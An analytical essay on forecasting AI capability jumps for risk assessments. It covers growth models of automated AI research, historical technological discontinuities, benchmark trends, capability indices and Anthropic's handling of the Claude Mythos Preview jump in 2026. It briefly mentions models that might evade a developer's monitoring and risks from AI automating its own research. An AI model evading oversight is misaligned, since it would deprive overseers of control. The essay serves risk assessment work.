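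Shah and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's plan, use a standard growth equation to ask whether such a loop would keep accelerating:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the quality of AI software, such as how efficiently it uses computing power. I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

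Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so I = cA. Putting this into the equation gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β).

Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β, because the problems are harder. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate goes up every time A doubles. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research. Progress accelerates without limit when r is above 1, continues at a constant growth rate when r is exactly 1, and slows down when r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows Ajeya Cotra's names for the two main outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

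Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so the next two take 5.6 and 5.2 months. If r is 1.9, they take 4.4 and 3.2 months. If r is 0.83, they take 6.4 and 6.8 months. In the first year, it would be hard to tell the case where r is 1.2 from the case where r is 0.83, even though growth is speeding up in the first and slowing down in the second.

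With r above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, about seven and a half years in the first case. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, capability can't become infinite on any date unless the time each AI system takes to build a better one shrinks towards zero. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

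That limit matters less to an assessor than to a mathematician. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. If every generation needed a new three-month run, a six-month assessment period would still have room for two. Two large jumps in capability would be enough to make the assessment useless, and developers can also improve a finished model without training a new one.

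### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data come from computer chess, where Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1. Shah and colleagues report that the central estimates in several other fields were above 1, but there was too little data to rule out a lower value. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible and that developers should prepare for it.

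Researchers have since produced estimates closer to modern AI. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by counting published papers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used an estimate of r from computer vision to simulate what would happen after AI took over AI research. The newest estimate is from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, who looked mainly at how fast the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen.

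| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the five ranges lies wholly above 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't trust it much, partly because a count of papers on language misses ideas that came from other fields. They also note that researchers need computing power for experiments, and that many automated researchers would have to share the same chips. If two-thirds of research output depends on those chips, their estimates fall to a third of their value, which puts all of them below 1.

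It isn't settled whether the shortage of chips would limit AI progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far thinking can replace experiments, and their answer depended on the model they used. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data rule out an explosion from software alone if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

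Tadepalli adds a second condition. Cheaper copies of a model that can do only some research tasks will eventually have to wait for people to do the rest, so AI must also take over new tasks fast enough. That condition looks easier to meet, with a central value of 3.45 against the same threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges fed into the simulation. The rate of efficiency gains matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

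If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times its present pace about a year and a half after full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought, the research institute that published the study, warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. It still considers it likely that progress would at first be more than three times as fast as today, but considers thirty times as fast out of reach without a major change of paradigm.

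These chances assume that AI has already taken over the research. To use them in the total-risk formula, an assessor would have to multiply them by the chance that this happens within the assessment period. If that chance were 10%, a made-up figure, the 60% would become 6%, close to the 5% in the first example.

### Acceleration without full automation

Faster AI development can undermine a risk assessment even without a self-sustaining loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to continue without more people or computing power. Their rough estimate of the actual gain in September 2026 was about 9%, and rising. About a month later, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of development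 in a year, although no one had shown that the process was sustaining itself.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient, and then the spurt ends. But at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, an overnight doubling would still equal more than three months of growth, which is over half the length of a six-month assessment period.

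METR found this kind of gap in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR replied that this argument misses the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people chose only the overall direction. In METR's view, that could still massively increase the pace of progress and lead to the harms Anthropic was trying to rule out.

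The missing scenario involved AI too advanced to count as ordinary assistance but not advanced enough to count as full automation. It fell between two capability levels, much as other scenarios fall between two dates. An assessor who asks only whether the last threshold is near will miss scenarios that occur before it is reached.

The evidence was also too coarse to support the conclusion. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to 49%. Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question. METR recommended adding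 an option for a chance below 1%, and tracking algorithmic efficiency and research spending as earlier warnings.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own test results and months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Ord and colleagues recommend backing up a doubtful argument with a second, independent one, since it is less likely that both are wrong. But here, part of the second argument was that nothing bad had happened yet, which no assessor can know in advance.

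### Yudkowsky and Soares on which curves matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more basic objection to relying on trends. They expect that someone will always be able to draw a smooth curve through the history of AI afterwards, but they doubt that it will be the curve that mattered, or that anyone could have picked it out beforehand.

Soares argued in 2018 that people will build AI in different ways, and that each design will have its own learning curve. The argument doesn't depend mainly on a single system learning in leaps, because each curve may well be smooth. But some of the curves will be very steep at the start, as Google's search engine's was when it went from not working to working a little. In Soares's account, AlphaZero's makers took AlphaGo's design apart and rebuilt it rather than just training it more, and the new system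 learned much faster. An assessor therefore can't predict how fast a new system will improve by extending the old system's curve.

Yudkowsky compares the arrival of artificial general intelligence to the Wright brothers' first flight, which he calls "just a Thing That Happens". A historian can fit the flight into a long story about travel and industry, but people who knew that story in 1903 could not have used it to predict the day it would happen.

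*Continuity Assumptions* answered that some curves will certainly jump, but mostly ones that hardly anyone cares about, and that the real disagreement is over the curves that matter. It also questioned whether a change of design differs much from ordinary training or scaling. The exchange didn't settle much, partly because either side can explain almost any event once it has happened. A curve fitted afterwards is weak evidence for gradual progress, but the ease of fitting one isn't evidence for a jump.

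Yudkowsky does accept that a trend can be a good guide if the graph is steady, if people know what a particular point on it means in practice, and if that point isn't far away compared with the length of the graph. A six-month forecast from several years of data easily meets the last condition, but the second is usually a problem. A company may predict its next score on a capability index to within a point or two and still not know at what score a model could evade the company's monitoring.

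### What defenders of fixed periods reply

The first defence is that attention is limited, and staff who spend a month on a remote scenario aren't spending it on a weakness that criminals are using now. It is also unclear where to stop, because anyone can make a scenario seem important by imagining a larger disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

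Price answers that this isn't the situation with AI, because the probabilities people claim for disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reply when the chance is 5% or 20%, but it doesn't help with a scenario that has one chance in a million. No assessor could finish a report that covered every imaginable jump, as some critics want. Assessors can at least use the total-risk formula to choose among scenarios, since any whose product is far below the risk under smooth progress can safely be left for later.

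Defenders of fixed horizons can also appeal to the evidence dilemma that Shah and colleagues describe, since assessors often can't do anything useful about a danger that nobody understands yet. This argument is convincing for technical defences against superintelligence, but less convincing for measures that don't depend on the details of the danger. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require reports on how much AI research is automated, write emergency plans, run war games, and prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres, all of which governments can do without knowing which model will cause the trouble.

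The best reply is probably that updating risk assessments often catches most surprises. If progress took a year and a half to reach ten times its present pace, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a company that reported every three to six months would publish three to six reports in that time, each starting from the latest models.

How well renewal works depends on the pace of progress and how long checking takes. If reports come out every six months, a change at a random moment comes, on average, three months before the next report. At twice the old pace, those three months bring progress that would once have taken six months, and at ten times the old pace, two and a half years. Outside review adds delay. METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March and sent Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April, by which time its findings no longer covered Anthropic's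 strongest model.

Some precautions also take longer to put in place than any reporting cycle. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. A new report every three months works well when the response is quick, such as cutting a model off from the internet, but it may come too late for these slower measures.

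## How often technologies and AI benchmarks have jumped

People who plan on gradual progress and people who distrust fixed assessment periods disagree first of all about how often large jumps happen, which is the chance of a jump in the formula for total risk. An assessor who puts that chance at one in a thousand will write a very different report from one who puts it at one in ten. The histories of older technologies and of AI test scores help narrow the range.

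### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts began its survey with inventions that people thought might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin and penicillin, and offered bounties for more suggestions. For each one, its researchers looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, extended that trend, and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record had arrived. By April 2020 they had done this for 38 trends.

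| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years of earlier progress | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can cause jumps in several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event. The best known is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives rose from around 0.5 to 2 times that of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times in 1945. At the old rate of two doublings per thousand years, the increase from 2 to 4,500, about eleven doublings, would have taken roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

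The first transatlantic telegraph cable caused a jump in the speed of sending a 140-character message equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. Until 1858 such a message went by ship and took more than a week. The cable worked for only about a month and took 16 hours to carry 98 words. A ship was still faster for anything over about 1,400 words, so a measure based on long letters would have shown no progress that year.

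The size of a jump also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which put it around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it is vertical. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

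### From the survey to a base rate

AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in nearly a third of the trends it studied. It looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so this share is at best a loose upper bound for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate sample of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If a thorough check confirmed a third of those, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and even that may be too high.

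Those shares cover whole histories, some of them centuries long. AI Impacts found about 0.001 large, clear jumps per trend per year. At that rate, the chance of one in a given trend is about 0.5% during a five-year assessment period and about 0.05% during a six-month period. Grace nevertheless came to think that jumps were more common than expected, partly because they accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

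An assessor can't take much comfort from the 0.05%, because it applies to jumps of a century or more. In computer chess, for example, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018, and Grace describes the trend as so smooth that a point four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out. But four years is eight times as long as a six-month assessment period. The survey has no count of jumps that small, and Grace lists the distribution of smaller steps among the questions still to answer.

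The survey also measures progress over time, so it doesn't directly test Google DeepMind's assumption, which is about inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The bomb was therefore partly like model D in the invented series, whose score rose because its developer suddenly spent much more. But spending can't fully explain the jump, because nuclear fission releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, and no amount of money spent on improving TNT would have closed that gap.

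Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Planes became faster and flew farther every few years after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did so in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liners. Grace points out that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile flew. They could not have predicted it from the record for crossing the ocean alone.

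Jumps were also often the start of faster progress. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, an assessor who sees a jump should also shorten the next assessment period.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers debated whether language models acquire skills suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. In one of its examples, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply once training reached about 2 × 10²² operations.

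Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that much of the apparent suddenness came from how the tests were scored. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under only two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, it improved smoothly. When they gave small models many more questions, those models sometimes got the answer exactly right.

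The effect is easy to reproduce with a 20-step task like the plan discussed earlier. If the steps are independent and the accuracy on each is p, the chance of completing the task is p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount from one model to the next, while the chance of completing the task roughly triples. A tester who ran the task 50 times with the weakest model would have a 56% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 260 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With fewer runs, the tester could easily record 0% for the weakest model and 36% for the strongest, and conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

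Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the cause, but if the task is a cyberattack, the harm still depends on the chance of completing the whole task, shown in the right-hand column of the table. The smooth measure is useful for forecasting as long as the assessor can convert it into the chance of harm, but the conversion magnifies mistakes. If the assessor forecasts a 95% success rate per step and is off by up to two percentage points either way, the chance of completing a twenty-step task could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. The assessor also has to know how many steps the attack takes. At 95% per step, a ten-step attack succeeds 60% of the time and a forty-step attack only 13%. A model that corrects its own errors will have a higher chance of success in each case.

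### Predicting scores from computing power

Later studies tested how well researchers can predict a model's test scores from the computing power used to train it. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extended trends across a tenfold increase in training compute. Its predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for an average over many tasks, and typically by 18 points for single tasks. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes around 17 months.

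Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in their scores. Using these factors, they could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler tests.

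Both studies support approximate continuity, because they relate scores to inputs or to other scores. An assessor still has to forecast the inputs. The larger error for single tasks is also more relevant, because the danger may come from one skill, such as finding flaws in software. Good and bad luck don't average out within one skill.

### How a capability index works

A single benchmark, or standard test, is of little use for following progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. A capability index joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method from item response theory, which designers of exams use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their model is

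score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ, an S-shaped curve, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope α is high when the benchmark's items are all about equally hard. A computer tries values for every model and benchmark until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model was tested on every benchmark, but enough models shared benchmarks to link the whole set.

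The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method. Epoch AI set its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The next table shows how a steady rise on such a scale looks on two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 150.

| Capability | Items of similar difficulty (α = 0.5) | Items of varied difficulty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1% | 27% |
| 145 | 8% | 38% |
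| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 155 | 92% | 62% |
| 160 | 99% | 73% |

At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, capability rises by 5 points in a little over four months. The best score on the benchmark with similar items would therefore go from 8% to 92% in less than nine months, with capability still rising at the same pace.

An index can also hide a real jump. It reduces every skill to one number, so if a model suddenly became excellent at one dangerous task and stayed ordinary at the rest, its score would hardly move. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. Models with similar index scores can also perform differently on particular kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from Epoch AI's own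 work, although the two roughly tie at the top of the index. Neither model reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task.

### The acceleration of 2024

The clearest change in the index came in 2024, around when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers have measured this change in several ways.

| Analysis | Slower rate, per year | Faster rate, per year | Slope ratio |
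|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 0.35 units, before April 2024 | 0.69 units, after | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 points, before April 2024 | 15.5 points, after | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points, non-reasoning models | 14 points, reasoning models | just over 2 |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio (the faster rate divided by the slower one) and a range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the change. It is based on only 17 record-setting models and does not compare its two straight lines with a smooth exponential curve.

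*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) applied a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each one predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's task-length measure. The best fit was two separate lines with a one-off jump between them, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no tools, showed no change in pace, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they are weak evidence about other skills.

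On Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, the one-off jump was 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the older rate. The reasoning line begins in September 2024 at 137.3 points, when the older line had reached about 132.6. OpenAI's o1, released that December, scored 142.7, about 16 months before the older line would have reached that score. AI Impacts would not have counted this as a jump, but a six-month assessment written in September 2024 by extending the old trend would have been badly wrong by the end of December.

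The jump would also have been hard to recognise at once. The first reasoning model on the list, o1-mini, scored 136.6, within the range of about 127 to 138 consistent with the older trend. The first score clearly outside that range came three months later, with o1. Ho and colleagues found a similar delay when they simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress, which their method usually detected within two or three months. But the method also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. If an assessor believes there is a 20% chance that progress has recently sped up, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never misses a real change. That is a good reason to investigate, but not much more.

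It is unclear whether this was a jump relative to inputs. Ho and colleagues describe reasoning models as a notable algorithmic improvement, which suggests that developers got more out of the same computing power. But in the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power for each answer. They have not published enough about those inputs for outsiders to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of greater inputs.

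The index had one break of this kind between December 2021 and September 2026, which gives a very rough base rate of about 0.2 a year, or a 10% chance in any six-month period. Because the estimate rests on a single event, the 90% range for that chance is about 0.5% to 39%. Even so, 10% is around two hundred times the figure for jumps worth a century of progress, and it is closer to what an assessor needs to know.

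### FrontierMath Tier 4

Some of the most striking changes since then have been on single benchmarks. In July 2025, Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The index can show whether this rise needed a jump. The best public model in July 2025 scored about 147.5, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. A curve of the kind Ho and colleagues use, drawn through those two scores, has a slope of about 0.36. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the actual scores of models in between, which can be compared with the curve.

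| Model | Index score | Tier 4 score on the curve | Actual Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 11% | below 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 74% | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 92% | 88% |

The fit is close, although the change of version makes the comparison less exact and the index itself includes FrontierMath results. Tier 4's problems seem to be about equally hard for AI, and fast but fairly steady progress was enough to get models through them. The curve rises from 10% to 90% over about 12 index points, or ten and a half months at the usual pace.

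This is a problem for an assessor who watches only the benchmark. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved fewer than one in ten of the Tier 4 problems, and its Fable 5, released six and a half months later in June 2026, solved nearly nine in ten. If Tier 4 had measured a dangerous skill, a report based on the first result would have been out of date by about the time it was due for renewal.

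Forecasting is hardest when scores are still close to zero. Ho and colleagues explain that nearly all the results for a new benchmark come from models that fail it, so the method tends to overestimate its difficulty. In December 2025, they warned about this for the hardest benchmarks of the time, and named Tier 4 as one of the most challenging. Anyone who relied on the estimated difficulty would have expected models to need longer than they did.

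### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

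The latest step, from 21% to 41.3%, looks most like a jump. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line, it equals almost four months of progress at the year's average pace. Since Astra already had scores in September, ordinary progress would account for about two of those months. The remaining lead of a month or two is too small to distinguish from the effect of using more computing per project.

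Over the whole year, the rise is consistent with fast, steady growth. If the best models gained about 15 points on the ECI in that time, as its trend implies, the slope is around 0.22, about three-fifths as steep as for Tier 4. A shallower slope makes sense for a collection of jobs that vary a lot in difficulty. The same curve would put the score at about 94% in November 2027, though unclear instructions in some projects may keep the highest achievable score lower.

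### Open problems in mathematics

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

By the standards of the technology survey, this was a jump over time. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* puts the half-life of notable conjectures at about 100 years, meaning that half are still open a century after they are proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about one-third of a problem from a list of 100 in six months, and would need 56 years to resolve 32. AI Impacts' conjectures are not the same as the problems on this list, but djbinder's own comparison also gives more than 34 years of progress in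 half a year. Both figures are well above the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

The index was rising by only about 7 points every six months and did not suddenly speed up in mid-2026. The most likely explanation for the jump in resolved problems resembles the one for the first flight across the Atlantic. AI had been getting better at mathematics for years, but this added almost nothing to the count of resolved problems until models could do research that had defeated professional mathematicians. Many old problems then became solvable at about the same time. FrontierMath would have given forecasters better warning of the jump than the history of open problems.

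Lists of successes alone would exaggerate the change. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, each solved for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that at most 1–5% of OpenAI's attempts had succeeded. The commenter also pointed to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* list of 50 open problems, for which a computer program can check any proposed solution. AI systems had solved 3 of them at the time. djbinder's count avoids this exaggeration because it starts from a fixed list of 100 and includes the 68 that nobody has solved.

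For a risk assessment, this case is the most worrying of the three. In June 2026, a forecaster relying on the historical record would have expected at most one of the 100 problems to be solved by December. A dangerous skill could emerge just as suddenly if it, too, makes no difference until a model is better than the best people.

### Forecasts made in advance

Forecasts made before the event are better evidence than curves drawn afterwards, and the index has a mixed record at forecasting. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn at the start of September 2024 would have given predictions that were too low over the next year. They deliberately chose the worst possible moment, just before reasoning models appeared.

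Their next forecast, which extended the trend from December 2025 to October 2028, was much more accurate. Converted to Epoch AI's scale, their line passes through about 164 points in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, a difference of less than two months of progress. Epoch AI also fitted a line to models released up to June 2026, using data from 1 September, and projected about 166 for September. Scores on the index shift a little as new results come in, but Astra's would have had to rise by more than 5 points to leave the projected range.

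That range is wide, though. Its upper edge is 5.6 points above the line, so a model almost five months ahead of the forecast would still have fallen within it. A forecast can therefore succeed by the usual statistical standard even if capability runs ahead of it by most of a six-month assessment period.

Forecasts of particular achievements have been less accurate than forecasts of the index, as the expert panel's estimate for the Millennium Prize Problems showed. Risk assessments usually depend on the first kind, because an accurate index score isn't enough to predict when a model will be able to do a specific dangerous task.

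Public records may also miss jumps inside AI companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, with each leader typically staying on top for about seven weeks. Progress looks very gradual by this measure, since at 14 points a year each new leader adds about 2 points on average. But Epoch AI's list has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which stood well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's internal index in April 2026. The best public model that month was less than 2 points above the projected line.

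## How Anthropic's assessments handled the Claude Mythos Preview jump

People who favour short assessment periods accept that capability will sometimes jump, but they expect frequent renewal and stated limits to catch a jump early enough. Critics of fixed periods doubt this. Anthropic's 2026 assessments are probably the best evidence so far, because a jump came within weeks of the company's first Risk Report.

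### From February to April 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The company's first Risk Report, dated 24 February, covered models up to that level of capability. METR notes that the report's argument about automated research applies to Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model".

On that same 24 February, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April and published its *System Card* (2026) and a separate assessment of alignment risk that day. Staff had been using the model for six weeks before the public could read any assessment of it.

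Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's internal systems.

Anthropic's current policy has a 30-day rule for internal models. If the 30 days had started on 24 February, they would have ended twelve days before the April documents appeared. But the company could have met even this rule if it had decided only in March that the risk was significantly greater.

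### The slope-ratio test

In the System Card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a new test for acceleration. The test uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index described in the previous section. Anthropic calculated the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

For this test, Anthropic keeps only the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. It then chooses a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

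Anthropic repeated the calculation with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Much of the difference comes from the length of the period after the breakpoint, because the same jump produces a higher ratio over two months than over four. Subtracting one from the ratio and multiplying the result by the number of months since the breakpoint removes this effect and gives the lead over the old trend in months.

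| Breakpoint | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year | Slope ratio | Months to Mythos Preview | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 4.4 | 3.8 months |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 6.6 months |

The two leads are much closer together than the two ratios, though they still differ by nearly three months.

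The score for Mythos Preview is uncertain. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and got error bars that it calls "quite large", mainly because few benchmarks are hard enough for a model this capable. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steep curve, like the first one in the previous section's invented example. A model at 160 would score 99.3% and a model at 165 would score 99.9%, so one or two wrongly marked answers could hide the difference.

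Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It tried removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as of each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a good deal with the data and the method.

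No earlier document had set a slope ratio at which Anthropic would act. The policy's threshold is reached when AI doubles the rate of progress, and a measured ratio above 2 only prompts an investigation into the cause.

### Four months ahead of the trend

The jump can also be estimated from Anthropic's graph, where Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a rise of 8 points in two months. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, that rise would have taken 8 ÷ 15.7 = 0.51 years, or about six months, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of the trend. This agrees well with the first row of the table and less well with the second. Scores read off a graph by eye could easily be off by a point or two, and a fitted line need not pass exactly through the score for Opus 4.6, which could explain the differences.

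Four months is longer than the shortest interval between Risk Reports and two-thirds as long as the longest. On the old trend, Anthropic would have had a model as capable as Mythos Preview in early August, shortly before it published its next full Risk Report on 14 August. A reader of the February report who prepared for ordinary progress until the next one would have faced all of that progress by 7 April, and perhaps much of it by 24 February, when the early version went into use.

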